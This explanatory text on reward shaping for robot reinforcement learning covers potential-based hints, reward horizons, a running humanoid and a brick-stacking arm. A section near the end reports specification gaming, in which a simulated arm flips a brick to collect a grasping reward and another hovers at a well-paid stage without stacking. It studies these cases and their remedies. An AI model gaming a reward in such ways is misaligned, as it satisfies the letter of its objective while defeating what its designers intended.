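Without discounting, the hints in a trial add up to the potential of its final state minus the potential of its starting state, so the total can depend on how the trial ends. Suppose a bicycle's potential is how many metres closer to the goal it is than when it started. The hints can then give more points to a bicycle that crashes than to one that stays upright, if the first gets closer to the goal. A bicycle that gains 300 metres and crashes collects 300 points in hints, while one that gains 200 metres and is still upright when time runs out collects 200.

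The remedy is to give every end state a potential of zero. The crash then gives a final hint of 0 − 300, which cancels everything the bicycle had collected and leaves only the task's own penalty for falling. Müller and Kudenko explain that each step's hint subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. They also apply the rule to trials that the training program cuts off at a time limit.

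Arriving at the goal triggers the same repayment. The reason to finish must therefore come from the task reward.

Setting the last potential to zero can itself cause problems. In one of Müller and Kudenko's experiments, a program had to cross a grid of squares within 250 steps, and the potentials were large negative numbers. Setting the last one to zero produced a large positive hint at the end of every trial, even when the program had run out of time. Some programs got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier trial had timed out. In theory they would have found the goal eventually, but they did not in the training time available.

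### Building a potential from distance or subgoals

Ng and colleagues tested their idea on a grid where the start and the goal are in opposite corners. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Random moves help as often as they hurt, so an attempt to approach the goal gains 0.8 of a square on average. This gives an estimate of how many steps are left, and they used it as a potential:

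Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) ÷ 0.8

Getting one square closer to the goal raises this potential by 1.25. After the step penalty, the program earns 0.25 for moving closer and loses 2.25 for moving farther away. Away from the edges, trying to approach the goal earns zero on average, and trying to move away loses 2. This potential is very close to the ideal one, although the designer needed to know only where the goal is and how often moves fail. Ng and colleagues also tried a potential half as large, and both versions sped up learning.

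For tasks with subgoals they used a grid with four numbered flags, which the program had to collect in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps required, the potential is:

Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5

The fraction is the share of the task remaining, assuming the program is halfway to its next target. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The program cannot earn a flag's 8 points twice because the state includes the number of flags it has collected. They compared this potential with a more carefully tuned estimate of the remaining steps.

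These potentials are systematic versions of the two kinds of reward that Matarić gave her foraging robots. Her reward for grasping a puck and her penalty for dropping it in the wrong place act like a potential for holding a puck, as long as the two are equal in size and nothing is discounted. Her homing reward is less safe, because it depends on whether the robot got closer to home but not on how much closer. With a reward of 1 for getting closer and a penalty of 1 for getting farther away, a robot could approach in ten short moves, return to where it started in one long move, and gain 9 points. With a hint proportional to the change in distance, the same moves would add up to zero.

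Distance is sometimes the wrong quantity to base a hint on. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill, and can do so only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A hint based on distance would discourage this. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential instead. Speed is also imperfect, because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction, but with suitable settings their programs learned the task reliably.

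### When a safe hint does not help

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that a robot will find it any sooner. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a paper on rewards for robots, describes designing potentials that lead efficiently to good policies as an unsolved problem.

Müller and Kudenko show that even a perfect potential can fail. They gave a Q-learning program the true value of every square on a 25-by-25 grid as its potential. When the entries in its table started at zero, the program learned quickly, though it took much longer to become stable. When the entries started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

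With this potential, the correct table entry is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. If the table starts at 1, every action the program has not tried looks better than the best one, so the program has to try them all, some repeatedly. If the table starts at −1, a mediocre action can look good once the program has tried it, and the program keeps choosing it.

Discounting causes another problem early in training. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the potential is 100. A step that raises the potential to 101 gives a reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, so the robot receives a small penalty for making progress. With negative potentials, discounting can instead reward a lack of progress. A bicycle 100 metres from its goal, with a potential of −100, receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = +1 for staying where it is. These rewards and penalties cancel over a whole trial, but an untrained learner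 responds to each one as it arrives.

To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. The constant preserves the designer's ranking of those states and corrects for both the task's usual reward and the starting Q-values in the table. In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, the programs found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting values. Choosing the constant is harder for a robot whose Q-values come from a neural network, because the network's estimates for states the robot has never visited can change at any time during training.

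### A running humanoid

Most tests of potential-based hints used grids or other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested such hints on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. They fixed its arms in place and trained it to run and turn at commanded speeds using its ten leg joints. The policy chose a target angle for each joint 100 times a second. Training used 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once and took about half an hour on one computer.

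The task reward encouraged the robot to match the commanded speeds. It penalised jerky commands, high torque and straining a joint, and deducted 100 for events that ended the trial, such as tipping over. Jeon and colleagues then added three common hints: keep the body upright, keep it 0.6 metres high, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forward. In one version, the robot was rewarded at every step for how well it followed the hints. In another, it was rewarded only for the change in that score from one step to the next, as with a potential. A third version had no hints. Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times and compared the results on the task reward alone.

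All three versions reached similar performance. The robots with potential-based hints learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. One likely reason is that the robot already received task reward at every step for matching the commands, so there was no long period without reward for a hint to shorten. The clearer benefit was consistency. The variance in the final result across ten runs was 0.946 with potential-based hints, 1.905 with direct hints and 2.025 with none.

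The robots without hints tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Turning the legs inward probably helped them stay upright early in training, and they never unlearned it. Both kinds of hint corrected the gait. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible policy. In practice, training often produces a worse policy, and a hint can influence which one.

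Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Robots with potential-based hints performed about as well across this range. With heavier direct hints, robots satisfied the hint at the expense of the task. The hint to stay upright hurt performance the most, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. A designer who uses potentials can therefore set the weights much less precisely, which helps because choosing weights takes much of the time spent on robot rewards.

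The hints in this experiment differed slightly from those in the theorem. Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 inside the hint and kept it at 0.99 for the rest of the learning, because they found that training was faster and much more stable without discounting in the hint. They accepted losing the theorem's exact guarantee, since the potentials no longer cancel completely. In addition to the harmless −Φ(s₀), the robot receives (1 − 0.99)·Φ(s), or one hundredth of the potential, for each later state it visits.

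*MAPL* (2026), which presents a more recent method for training walking robots, reports mixed results with the same technique. Rewards based on potential differences helped the method outperform its rivals on four simulated tasks. But when the researchers added these rewards to two of the rivals, learning often became unstable or stopped improving early. The researchers suspect that the rivals' own rewards were poorly structured. Others are trying to spare designers the work of writing a potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images helps supply the potential. The program can keep improving it during training because the guarantee also covers potentials that change over time.

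A potential-based hint is the wrong choice when the designer wants the hinted behaviour itself. Humanoids given the direct height hint ran with their bodies 0.596 metres high on average, almost exactly the requested 0.6 metres, while those given the potential-based hint averaged 0.639 metres. If the requested height was only a rough guide to good running, the second result is better, because the robot could run at a height that suited its gait. If the robot has to fit under something, the designer needs the direct reward. The bicycle controller of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), designed to transfer from simulation to a real machine, is rewarded for balance, speed and steering together. A rider wants all three from the finished bicycle, so these rewards should not cancel out.

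## A simulated walking biped: why hints shorten the search

A potential-based hint leaves the best policy unchanged, but a robot may still take a very long time to find that policy. In the early 2000s Adam Laud, a doctoral student of Gerald DeJong at the University of Illinois, tried to work out why some hints shorten the search and others do not. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) proposed that the difference depends on how far ahead a learner has to look, and tested the idea on a grid and on a simulated two-legged walker.

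### How far ahead a learner has to look

Take a corridor of 100 cells, closed at the start, with a reward just past the last cell and nothing before it. A robot without hints steps forward or back at random. Let t(k) be the average number of moves it needs to get from cell k to the next cell. Half of its attempts succeed at once. The other half take it back a cell, and it has to make up the lost ground before it can try again:

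t(k) = 1 + ½ · [ t(k−1) + t(k) ], so t(k) = t(k−1) + 2

From the first cell, it needs two moves on average to advance one cell, because half of its attempts run into the closed end. It therefore needs four from the second cell, six from the third and 200 from the last. The total is 10,100 moves on average, and a corridor twice as long takes about four times as many.

Now suppose the robot gets a correct hint after every move, +1 for going forward and −1 for going back. If it follows the hint from the start, it arrives in 100 moves. If it has to discover the right direction separately in each cell, it needs about 200, because half of its first choices are wrong and each mistake adds two moves. The hint saves time because the robot can learn from its first move, without having to reach the end.

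Laud's reward horizon is the number of decisions a learner has to make before the rewards separate good actions from bad ones. At the start of the corridor, the horizon is 100 without the hint and 1 with it. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if an action that is within ε of the best over the next H steps is also within 2ε of the best in the long run. This condition has to hold only in states that a near-optimal policy might reach, just as a tennis player, in Laud's example, does not need to practise returning a smash while facing backwards.

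Laud proved that the horizon dominates the training time of one simple algorithm. For a horizon of H steps, the algorithm tries every H-step plan from a state, picks the best first action, and moves on to the next state. The number of states in the task does not affect its training time, but the number of plans can grow exponentially with H. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 plans at a horizon of 1 and over a million at a horizon of 10. Long horizons slow training less when many plans lead to the same places. On an open grid, a robot can reach 2H² + 2H + 1 squares within H moves, which is 221 squares for a horizon of 10.

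### Fewer and rougher hints on a grid

Laud tested whether the horizon also matters for a standard algorithm by running Q-learning on a grid like the one Ng and colleagues had used. The grid had 100 squares on each side, and the goal was 198 moves from the start. Since a fifth of the moves went in a random direction, even a perfect policy would need about 250 moves. In general, training took longer as the horizon increased.

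Laud uses the term "opportunity value" for the change in the state's true value, and proved that using it as the hint reduces the horizon to 1. With this hint, the program came within a few hundred moves of the best possible trip after two million training moves, even though its table started with random numbers between −75 and 75. Without hints, it needed about 19 million training moves to bring its average trip below 5,000 moves.

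Since designers rarely know the true values, Laud tested how much of this knowledge he could leave out. In subgoal shaping, the designer gives a high potential to a few states that a good policy passes through and a low potential to the rest. One version used the true values, but only for diagonal lines of squares up to ten moves apart. Another used rough guesses for squares along the left and top walls. Both sped up learning, though less when the subgoals were farther apart, partly because a random move can put the robot beside a subgoal instead of on it, so it is penalized even though its route is good.

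In dynamic shaping, the designer supplies only a rule for recognising progress, and the program works out the size of the hints from experience. On the grid, the rule was that moving up or right is good. After each such move, the program raised the potential of the new square towards a level about 35 points above that of the old square. It learned the task in about 800,000 moves, as fast as with a fixed hint that gave a horizon of 12. When the rule covered only one of the two directions, learning took about 3.5 million moves, about as many as with a horizon of 34.

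Devidze (2024) develops related methods in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In one, an expert adjusts the rewards to suit the learner's current policy. In another, the learner designs its own rewards during training.

### Teaching the biped to walk

*Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Laud and DeJong, 2002) compares fixed and dynamic hints on a simulated biped, and Laud's thesis describes the experiment in detail. The biped has two stiff legs with rounded feet, joined by a bar. It can rock from side to side, lean forwards and backwards, and swing whichever leg is off the ground. Its motors are too weak to force it along a chosen path, so it has to build up momentum by rocking. At each decision, the program chooses one of four pushes for the rocking and one of four for the swinging leg, which gives 16 possible actions. An episode lasts about a minute, or 30 decisions.

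The task reward is the length of each step, so the biped has no long no-reward phase. Without hints, it soon managed to stumble forward about 6 metres per episode. But the reward can mislead it, because a very long step may leave it about to fall or able to take only short steps. Laud's hint penalised the biped for missing a target angle for rocking, A_r, and another for swinging the leg, A_s:

F = −|a_r − A_r| − |a_s − A_s|

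Here a_r and a_s are the angles the biped actually reached. Laud tried four pairs of targets. One pair, the control, came from the best policy the program had learned without hints, and the other three were guesses. The distances are the approximate levels that the biped reached within 10,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs:

| Targets | Rocking (radians) | Swinging (radians) | Fixed hint | Dynamic hint |
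|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 m | 11.5 m |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7 m | 11.5 m |
| Control | 0.15 | 1.02 | 12 m | 12 m |
| Large | 0.3 | 1.2 | 12.5 m | 13 m |
| No hint | – | – | 12 m | – |

With good targets, the fixed hint worked very well, and the biped reached 12 metres in fewer than 3,000 episodes with the control pair. With the small targets, it did worse than the biped without a hint had done almost from the start of training. The penalty is not a change in potential, so it changed the task, and the biped learned to make small movements because it was rewarded for them. A short horizon helps a robot learn quickly, but the robot may learn the wrong behaviour.

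Laud based the dynamic hint on the rule that scuffing the feet is bad. For the first 500 episodes, the biped acted at random without hints. The program scored each step by its average walking speed minus the speed at which the swinging foot hit the ground, and adjusted the targets to fit these scores. The biped then trained with the adjusted targets and walked badly at first, but it passed 11 metres sooner than without hints, whichever targets it had started from.

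Laud also tried a more realistic version with random variation in the motors and a table of 944,784 entries, up from 32,000. After 10,000 episodes, the biped walked more than 10 metres with the dynamic hint and less than 8 without it. He had to divide the hint by four because at full size it penalized good actions too heavily when they happened to turn out badly.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of delay more directly. They gave the biped a successful hint after every action, or the average of the saved hints after every 5 or 15 actions. The biped reached 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with immediate hints, 2,700 with hints every 5 actions, 4,500 with hints every 15, and 7,000 with none. This order matches the theory's prediction, but giving the average of the saved hints instead of their sum also reduced the total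 hint reward, to about a fifteenth with hints every 15 actions. Some of the slowdown may come from this smaller total.

### A hint as a first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based hints are equivalent to adjusted starting Q-values. The proof compares two programs that go through the same experiences. In a simple case, program A receives hints and its table of Q-values starts at zero. Program B receives no hints, but each entry in its table starts at the potential of that entry's state, Φ(s).

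Let D(s, a) be the amount by which an entry has changed since the start. The proof is by induction. At first D is zero for both programs. Suppose that it is still the same for both after some number of updates. Each program now takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches s′. The error that each one corrects is:

A: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max D(s′, a′) − D(s, a)

B: r + γ·max[ Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′) ] − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

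Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ available in s′, so it can move outside the maximum over those actions, which makes the two errors identical. Both programs therefore make the same change, and D stays equal between them after every update.

B's entries are always higher than A's by Φ(s). This difference does not affect most common ways of choosing actions, including usually taking the best action and occasionally a random one.

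Wiewiora warns that a bad potential can slow the search for the goal, because the potential is in effect a first guess at the value function. The time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the starting Q-values are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are too high, at least when actions have predictable results.

For example, suppose the goal lies to the north-east and the potential is minus the distance to it. The corridor runs east before turning north, but partway along it a dead end leads four cells north. The hint is positive for every step into the dead end and negative for every step out. These hints cancel over a round trip, so the best policy is still to stay out.

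Now suppose that the only task reward is 10 at the goal, with no discounting, so no task reward in the alley counteracts the hint. A robot that takes the action with the highest Q-value nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks a direction at random, goes deeper or stays at the wall about 95% of the time. By the same method as for the corridor, it needs about 153,000 moves on average to get from the wall back to the junction, compared with 20 for a robot moving entirely at random. Each extra cell makes the hinted robot's escape take about 19 times as long.

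The true value of every cell in this example is 10, but the potential starts every estimate below zero. The same potential would be much closer to the true values if the task reward were −1 for each step and 0 for reaching the goal. Each cell's true value would then be minus the length of the remaining route, and that route is at least as long as the distance to the goal. The robot's estimates for the alley would start too high and fall as it spent time there, until leaving had a higher Q-value than staying. How useful a hint is therefore depends on the task reward as well as the potential.

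### Shifting the potential

Müller and Kudenko use this dependence to calculate the constant that they add to a potential. When a robot tries an action for the first time, its Q-value rises only if the reward, including the hint, is greater than (1 − γ)·Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting Q-value. Ideally this would happen only for steps that increase the potential. If r is the usual task reward for a step, the constant is:

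b ÷ (γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)·Q₀ − r

For example, suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the table starts at zero and γ is 0.95. Then b is 1, and the formula lowers every potential by 20. This shift adds 1 to the hint for every step that does not end the trial, which cancels the −1 reward.

Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot have the same effect. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, the highest and lowest potentials can differ by at most 1. Otherwise, the robot may receive the wrong incentive when a trial ends.

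Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift on programs that estimate Q-values with a neural network. In Cart Pole, where a cart must balance a pole and gets a reward of 1 per step, the potential was higher when the pole was more upright. This potential helped when b was zero or negative, but the program almost completely failed when b was positive. In Mountain Car, where the reward is -1 per step, the program solved the task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and 1 gave the best policies. Both results agree in direction with the formula, though Cart Pole was not sensitive to the exact value of b.

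### When hints provably save practice

Even a well-scaled hint saves little practice if there is not much of the task to rule out. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved that a hint can reduce the practice needed by excluding parts of the task. They assume that the designer has a rough estimate of each state's value and that the true value is never more than β times the estimate, so β times the estimate is an upper limit on what the robot can gain by going to that state.

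Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal to the left, and the true value of its starting cell is 0.8. The designer's estimate for the cell to the right is 0.3. If β is 1.5, the true value of that cell is at most 0.45, so the program can rule out that cell and every cell beyond it after a few visits. If β is 3, the limit is 0.9, and the robot may have to explore the whole right-hand side.

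Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, which is the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of their upper bound is proportional to:

β · √( states not ruled out × actions × trials )

Ruling out three quarters of the states therefore halves this term, if everything else stays the same. In the simulations, the estimates helped much more in a corridor with a long useless side than in one that led only towards the goal. Small errors in the estimates made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning.

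The proof does not cover the usual practice of adding a hint to the reward. Gupta and colleagues instead use the designer's estimates to scale their program's existing bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. They also cap the program's own value estimates at the limits that the designer's estimates imply.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that predicts how standard programs with neural networks perform. Their measure, the effective horizon, is close to Laud's idea. It is roughly the number of steps ahead a program must search exhaustively if it evaluates what comes after by acting at random. They calculated it for 155 tasks from video games and grid worlds.

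In 104 of these tasks, one step was enough, because the action that gave the best results when followed by random play was also the best action overall. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy within five million training steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon also predicted the effects of reward shaping and of starting from a pretrained policy. None of the earlier measures it was compared with could explain both effects, because none accounted for both the reward and the starting policy.

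### Neural networks and continuous movement

Wiewiora's proof relies on a table in which changing one entry does not affect the others. In a neural network, changing one estimate can change others too. A designer could train the network to match the potential at the start, but later updates might erase that initial guess before the robot reached the states where it would help, whereas a hint in the reward would still be there. Wiewiora suggested that hints might keep some advantage for this kind of learner in continuous tasks, but left the question open.

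The results of Laud and of Gupta and colleagues also depend on returning to the same state many times, which a robot with continuous joint angles almost never does. Laud rounded the biped's angles and speeds so that states would repeat, but this grouped different positions into one state, and the best action could depend on how the biped had got there. Its performance jumped up and down during training with the coarse table and improved much more steadily with the fine one. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid another difficulty by using only tasks in which the same action always has the same result, which is not true of a foot on a slippery floor.

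Fast control also makes it more likely that discounting will turn a hint for progress into a penalty. Müller and Kudenko show that when the potential is positive, it has to rise by more than Φ(s)·(1 − γ)/γ in a time step for the hint to be positive. Suppose a robot's potential is the distance it has covered in metres, γ is 0.99, and it has covered 5 metres. It then has to gain more than 5 centimetres in a single time step. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second and acts 100 times a second gains only 1 centimetre per time step, so it receives a small penalty even as it moves forward. Jeon and colleagues avoided this by leaving the discount out of the hint for their running humanoid.

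They also point out that, in theory, a potential-based hint does not change the policy gradient. If so, the hint can speed up training only by making the gradient easier to estimate from a limited number of trials. This may be another reason the hint made the humanoid learn only slightly faster, even though earlier studies on grids and other small problems had reported large gains.

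## A robot arm that stacks bricks: rewarding one stage after another

Laud's simulated biped earned reward from its first stumbling steps, so hints only had to improve its walking. A robot arm rewarded only for putting one brick on top of another earns nothing until it has done several different things in the right order. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind taught a simulated arm this task by rewarding it at each stage, with a larger reward at each later stage.

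### The odds of stacking by chance

The simulated arm was modelled on the Jaco, a real robot arm, and had six arm joints and three finger joints. Two Lego Duplo bricks lay loose on a table. The policy set the speed of all nine joints every 50 milliseconds, and a trial lasted 150 of these steps, or 7.5 seconds. In that time the arm had to bring its fingers around one brick, close them, lift the brick without dropping it, line it up with the other brick and set it down.

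Popov and colleagues also trained the arm separately on two parts of the task, lifting a brick and stacking one that started in its grip. The arm learned both from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so random movement must sometimes have succeeded at each. The full task requires both successes within the same few seconds. Their probabilities multiply, so random movement almost never earns the reward.

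Learning even the separate parts of the task required more than a suitable reward. The program used a form of Q-learning for continuous movement, in which neural networks learn from stored experience. When it updated the networks once per step of practice, it made no visible progress on stacking a held brick in a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps. The designers also gave the program the bricks' positions relative to the fingers. Without this information, it needed two to three times as much practice.

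### A reward for each stage

The full reward depends on how far the arm has got. The program goes down this table at every step and applies the first row that fits:

| Situation | Reward per step | What it tells the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The first brick is on the second | 1 | This is success |
| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 + 0.25·h(distance from the brick to its place on the second) | Hold the brick up and carry it to the other one |
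| The fingers are at the first brick | 0.125 | Stay at the brick |
| None of these | 0.125·h(distance from the fingers to the brick) | Move the fingers to the brick |

Grasping and lifting share a row because the designers assumed that a brick could be 3 centimetres up only if the arm was holding it. The function h turns a distance into a number between 0 and 1:

h(d) = 1 − tanh²(w·d)

The value of h is 1 at zero distance, 0.42 when w·d is 1, and 0.07 when w·d is 2. Farther away than that, moving a little closer barely changes h. The designer chooses w, which sets how far away the arm can be and still get useful guidance.

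The arm always receives more reward per step in a later stage than in an earlier one. Approaching the brick gives at most 0.125 per step, carrying it gives between 0.25 and 0.5, and stacking it gives 1. The reward is flat while the fingers are at the brick, so it doesn't guide the arm to close them. The arm has to discover this by chance, though it now starts from the right place.

Popov and colleagues compared this reward with three simpler ones, training ten networks for each condition. They also repeated the comparison with some trials starting with the brick already in the gripper:

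| Rewards given | All trials start with both bricks on the table | Some trials start with the brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking (1) | No learning | No learning |
| Lifting (0.25) and stacking | Learned to lift, very slowly | Some networks learned to stack |
| Reaching (0.125), lifting and stacking | Learned to lift much sooner, but got no further | Better than with table starts |
| All three, plus the two distance terms | Learned to stack | Learned to stack faster and more reliably |

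With the full reward, the arm learned the task in under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real arms less than ten hours. The best stacking policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

The arm could learn to stack a held brick from the final reward alone, yet the third version, surprisingly, stopped at lifting. One likely reason is that an arm that dropped the brick now lost 0.25 for every step the brick was down, whereas in the separate exercise it lost nothing. An arm that lifted the brick at once and held it up for the whole trial would earn 37.5 points. A policy that stacked reliably earned over 100, but the arm had no guidance on how to get from lifting to stacking. The second distance term supplied it.

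### Starting further along

Designers can also supply knowledge by starting some trials with the brick already in the gripper. Rewards spread backwards through the Q-values, as they did from the end of Smart and Kaelbling's corridor, so a robot learns fastest about states close to the reward. If it starts in one of those states, random movement can finish the task. However, when the only reward was for stacking, an arm that started with the brick on the table still had to pick it up before reaching any state from which it could succeed.

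A finer version closed this gap. A controller that had already learned the task moved the arm for a random number of steps, and the learner took over from there. The starting points now covered the whole route, and all ten networks learned to stack within a million steps with the stacking reward alone. A million steps takes less than an hour on 16 arms and is about a tenth of the practice that the full staged reward had needed. However, this method requires a controller or a person that can already do the task.

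*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for simulated arms. Its program, OmniReset, places the arm and the object directly in four kinds of state: the gripper away from the object, the gripper close to it, the object held in mid-air, and the object at or near its goal. To produce these states, OmniReset calculates 1,000 possible grasps of the object and nudges it out of its goal position with small random forces. A designer specifies only the object, the goal positions and the area where the arm works.

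All six tasks, which included stacking cubes, inserting a peg and screwing a leg into a table, used the same reward function. It gave 1 for success, up to 0.1 for keeping the gripper near the object and up to 0.1 for keeping the object near its goal, with penalties for abrupt movement and unsafe states. The arm first learned to succeed when it started near the goal, then gradually from farther away. Its final success rates were 95% for inserting the peg, 94% for screwing in the table leg and 90% for fitting a drawer into a cabinet. Yin and colleagues found that the range of starting states mattered most and that moderate changes to the reward weights had little effect.

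In the drawer task, the arm never took a firm grip. It flipped the drawer over repeatedly and pushed it into the cabinet. A staged reward with a large bonus for grasping would have discouraged this solution, because its designer has to decide in advance how the robot should do the task. Yin and colleagues trained a second policy to copy the one learned in simulation, using camera images. On a real arm, it succeeded at the peg task 85% of the time but at the drawer task only 15%. They attribute failures in flipping the drawer to small differences between the simulated and real control of the arm.

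### The flipped brick

While designing their rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures. In one, the arm turned the first brick upside down and left it on the table. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, made this a standard example of a robot that satisfies a reward as written without doing what the designer wanted.

The faulty reward measured the height of the brick's underside, which is zero when the brick stands upright on a table. Lifting the brick raises its underside, but so does turning the brick upside down, because that face is then on top. The designers wanted to reward the arm for holding the brick, and they had assumed that a high underside always meant the arm was holding it.

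Krakovna and colleagues first described the reward as depending on the height of the brick's underside. A reader asked why the arm had not stacked the brick upside down on the other one, which would have raised the underside further. Krakovna explained in a comment on *Specification gaming* that the reward was a fixed bonus for grasping, given once the underside was more than 3 centimetres up. Extra height earned no more reward, so the arm gained nothing by doing anything harder than flipping the brick.

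Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller definition of success would also require the top of the red brick to be above its bottom, and the bottom to line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in the reward matter more as algorithms improve.

*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a DeepMind study of arms that stack oddly shaped objects, closed this loophole by measuring the height of each object's centre, which hardly changes when a brick is turned over. Its lifting stage also required that height to be more than 10 centimetres. The longest object was 15 centimetres, so standing it on end would put its centre only about 7.5 centimetres up.

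Defining a successful stack was still difficult. On the real robots, the centre of the top object had to be at least 2.5 centimetres above the centre of the bottom one and within 3 centimetres of it horizontally, and the gripper had to be fully open. Popov's formula did not require the gripper to let go. In simulation, where a program can check contact directly, the top object also had to touch the bottom one and nothing else that could hold it up, such as the robot or the side of the basket.

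*CoorDex* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to pick up a bottle while walking, counts the bottle as held if the robot's fingertips are on average less than 10 centimetres from it and at least two of them, including the thumb, press on it with a force of more than 1 newton. Until then, the robot earns rewards only for approaching. In a related task, it earns nothing for opening a refrigerator door unless it is touching the door. These conditions keep the robot from earning the reward for a later stage without completing the earlier one.

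### Staying at a well-paid stage

In another of Popov's failures, the arm learned to hold the brick but did not stack it. To finish the stack, it would have lost the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

A larger reward for the later stage may not be enough to make the arm attempt it. Suppose an arm earns 0.5 per step for holding its brick just above the other one. If it tries to place the brick, it earns 1 per step for the rest of the trial when it succeeds and nothing when it fails. Trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. If hovering earned 0.9, the arm would have to succeed more than 90% of the time, and one that has barely practised placing bricks would do better to hold still. The gap between the two rewards therefore has to be large enough to make up for the risk of failing.

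The incentive to finish the stack also depends on whether the trial continues afterwards. Popov's trials ran for all 150 steps, so a finished stack kept earning 1 per step. If the trial had ended on success, an arm that stacked the brick with 100 steps left would have earned only 1 point for doing so, while one that hovered until the end could have earned up to 50.

Rewarding changes in progress, as a potential function does, removes most of this incentive, but only if the hint includes the discount factor. Without it, the robot receives a small extra reward at every step for being in a state with high potential, as Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid did. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Robo-Dopamine* that this extra reward can give a robot an incentive to stop short of the goal. Their progress measure runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and a neural network estimates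 it from camera images.

Over a trial that never ends, a robot that stays at 0.9 collects a total of 0.9 from these payments, one that finishes and stays at 1 collects 1, and one that slips back to 0.3 and stays there collects 0.3. With these payments alone, a robot at 0.9 should try to finish only if its chance of success is above 86%. With the discount factor in the hint, only the task's own reward for finishing affects this choice, so the robot should try to finish if it has any chance of success.

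Tan and colleagues tested this on three tasks with a real arm. The arm succeeded 85.0% of the time with the correct form. Without it, the success rate was 41.3%, because the arm learned to reach a state that was good enough and stop there. The running humanoid did not have this problem, but its task has no final step to put off.

*Beyond Pick-and-Place* added a fifth stage, in which the gripper moves away from the finished stack. *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the same stages as separate exercises that the program learns alongside the main task. The main task has a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when the stack is standing and the gripper is at least 10 centimetres from the top object.

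### Distance rewards that lead to a dead end

A reward based on distance can also trap a robot when there is no high-reward stage it would lose by moving on. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, the point on the robot's side closest to the goal may score higher than every point on the way around. Researchers call such a point a local optimum because any small move away from it lowers the score.

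In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a reward that a program receives at the end of a trial. The reward is 1 if the robot reaches the goal, and otherwise minus the remaining distance. Reaching the goal still earns the highest reward, but a program that improves its policy in small steps may never learn to do so.

A program can also get trapped without a wall in its way. In one of their tasks, a program moved around a grid of 169 squares and switched them on or off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong squares, and no correct move increased it. But the untrained program switched squares almost at random, which usually made the picture worse, so it soon learned never to switch any. In the video game Minecraft, a program that had to copy a structure stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 trials.

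Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two trials with the same policy, start and goal. If the policy is heading for a trap, at least one of the two will probably end there. Each trial then treats the other's final position, x, as a place to avoid. If a trial ends at s and the goal is g, its reward is 1 for success and otherwise:

min[ 0, −(distance from s to g) + (distance from s to x) ]

Suppose the trap is 2 metres from the goal. If both trials end there, the distance between them is zero and each scores −2. If one ends there and the other ends 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the trap, the second scores −5 + 4 = −1, which is better than −2 even though it ended farther from the goal. The trap therefore becomes less attractive as the policy ends more of its trials there. When one trial reaches the goal, the other is equally far from the goal and from the first trial's endpoint, so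 it scores 0. This leaves the ordinary sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The program always learns from the trial that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that trial succeeded or if the two ended within a set distance of each other. Without this rule, it would learn to imitate the trial that had gone furthest into the trap.

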